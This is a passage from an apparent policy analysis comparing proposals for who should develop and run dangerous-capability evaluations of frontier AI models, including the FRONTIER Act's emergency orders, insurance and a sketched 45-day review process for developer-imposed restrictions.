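But the Forum's advice on repeating tests would have helped in the dispute over Anthropic's AI research threshold. The Forum recommends repeating tests whose results are surprising or close to a threshold, and gives the example of a model that falls narrowly below a threshold for autonomous AI research. Anthropic reported such a result in August 2026, and METR had to rely on scores the company supplied. Under the Forum's approach, Anthropic could have invited someone to rerun the tests but would not have had to. If the rerun had contradicted Anthropic, the company would still have made the final decision.

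### Which body should write which test

Whoever decides whether a model is dangerous needs tests, and the best body to develop them may depend on the danger. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose first asking who is able to develop a test, then which of those bodies is most suitable.

An organization's ability to evaluate a model depends on its expertise, money and security clearance, and on how much access to the model the work requires. Its suitability depends on its speed and independence. Independence matters more as the potential harm to the public grows, and less if a government can verify that a test works. A company could therefore write a test for its own model if outsiders could easily tell whether the test was good.

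The paper applies this to three examples:

| Test | Why it matters who writes it | Recommended author |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons? | Needs classified information and deep access to the model | Government institutes |
| Does a model help people towards such weapons using unclassified information? | Needs rare expertise but no secrets | Outside groups with public funding, and possibly the companies |
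| Can people misuse a model for hacking, tested through black-box access? | Needs skills that exist inside and outside government | Outside groups with public funding, and possibly the companies |

The third recommendation is useful to compare with the NSA's classified benchmark. Thurnherr and colleagues thought much of the information needed to test for cyber misuse was not classified. A government could use both secret and open tests and publish the results of the open ones.

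Their framework partly draws on *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which examined nine inspection systems in other industries. Public bodies tended to be more involved where the risks were high and the information was sensitive, although too much public involvement could make a system less efficient.

Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that a public body negotiate access on behalf of outside evaluators. An evaluator would then depend less on the developer's goodwill for its next assignment. A government could combine this with any of the designs, and could try it without first settling who should make the final decision.

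### Evidence, staff and speed

The designs give the decisive power to different people:

| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | How a developer can challenge the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, normally | The developer, after a verifier's opinion | The developer's records, staff and systems | It can reject the verifier's advice, but risks an emergency order |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | The Secretary of Commerce | A verifier's warning or the government's own assessment | A hearing at the department, then federal court |
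| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, through its price and conditions | Whatever it demands before giving cover | Find another insurer |
| The Forum's approach | The developer | Its own tests and any outside work it invites | No need |

Every outside body on this list depends on the developer for evidence. A legal right to unredacted records is the best remedy proposed, but a verifier still has to know what to ask for, and a company could avoid running a test that might produce unwelcome results. Insurers can encourage disclosure by charging more for anything the developer refuses to show them, but this fails if the developer decides that secrecy is worth the higher premium.

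Every proposal faces a shortage of skilled staff. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes compulsory vetting of models before release, by either licensed verifiers or the Commerce Department's testing centre. The paper says the centre's $15 million budget is too small to assess models systematically. Anthropic's deal with Accenture averages more than 13 times that amount a year, for work at one company.

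Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do the checking at first because no market of independent private assessors exists yet. Approved private assessors could gradually take over, while the government kept the power to step in. This approach avoids licensing weak assessors just to have some, but the government would have to hire from the same small group of experts as everyone else.

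Speed may be the hardest problem. Anthropic announced four Mythos models between April and November 2026, so a verifier that reported every six months could easily describe a model that the company had already replaced. To deal with this, the FRONTIER Act requires an extra report within seven days if a verifier decides that its earlier conclusions no longer hold, but the verifier still needs time to reach that decision.

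The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework in which the Commerce Department's centre must test models before release but cannot block them. If the centre misses its deadline, developers may go ahead with the release. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's capacity. The deadline would prevent the centre from delaying a release indefinitely, but it would also give developers a reason to answer the centre's questions slowly.

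### Restrictions that expire unless someone confirms them

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model immediately on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. This emergency order would expire within 45 days unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order supported by written findings. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary would need new findings to renew it.

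A developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the department would have to decide within another 30 days. The Secretary would have to justify the order but could choose the hearing officer. Courts could review a final order, but they could review a preliminary order by itself only on constitutional grounds. If the department had used this procedure to shut down Fable 5 in June, the 19-day shutdown could have ended before the hearing did, probably without court review.

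The bill gives evaluators some protection. Its definition of deployment excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can evaluate it, so an order that suspended only deployment would not affect evaluators' access.

These time limits apply to the government, but a law could put similar limits on developers. None of the proposals above does so, and the following version is only an illustration:

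- **Day 0.** A developer decides that a model is dangerous and restricts it at once.
- **Day 5.** It gives an outside body its test results, its reasons and a list of the kinds of user it has excluded.
- **Days 6–45.** The body's experts repeat the most important tests under supervision at the developer's offices.
- **Day 45.** The body confirms the restriction for 90 days, narrows it or rejects it, and publishes its reasons. Either side can appeal to a court or an independent panel.

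If the body misses the deadline, the restriction expires. Forcing a public release at that point would be reckless, because an understaffed body could then put a dangerous model on the market by falling behind. A safer rule would end only the developer's right to turn away qualified evaluators on grounds of danger, and the developer could still refuse to sell the model.

This deadline gives the developer a better incentive than the one the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, because a developer that withheld evidence until day 45 would lose the restriction it wanted. The outside body could also agree that the public should not have a model but find no good reason to exclude a supervised university team.

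For Mythos Preview, the 45 days would have ended on 22 May, 18 days before Anthropic released Fable 5. The body would probably have confirmed the public restriction, because the UK institute's tests supported Anthropic's alarm. Independent researchers could still have gained a chance to measure the unfiltered model's error rate and its skill at building exploits, which Fable 5 did not offer them.

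The outside body would need enough staff to keep up. Suppose it can finish two reviews a month but developers send it three. The backlog grows by one case a month, so after three months a new case waits about a month and a half. From then on, restrictions would start to expire because nobody had reviewed them, and evaluators would gain access to some models that should have stayed restricted.

A developer could avoid the process by giving a commercial reason for the restriction, such as a shortage of computing power. It would then have to stop telling customers and governments that it was withholding the model for safety. The process would also not cover a model that a developer wrongly considered safe, because there would be no restriction to review. To catch those mistakes, the outside body would need the power to examine "below the threshold" findings, perhaps by reviewing a random sample.
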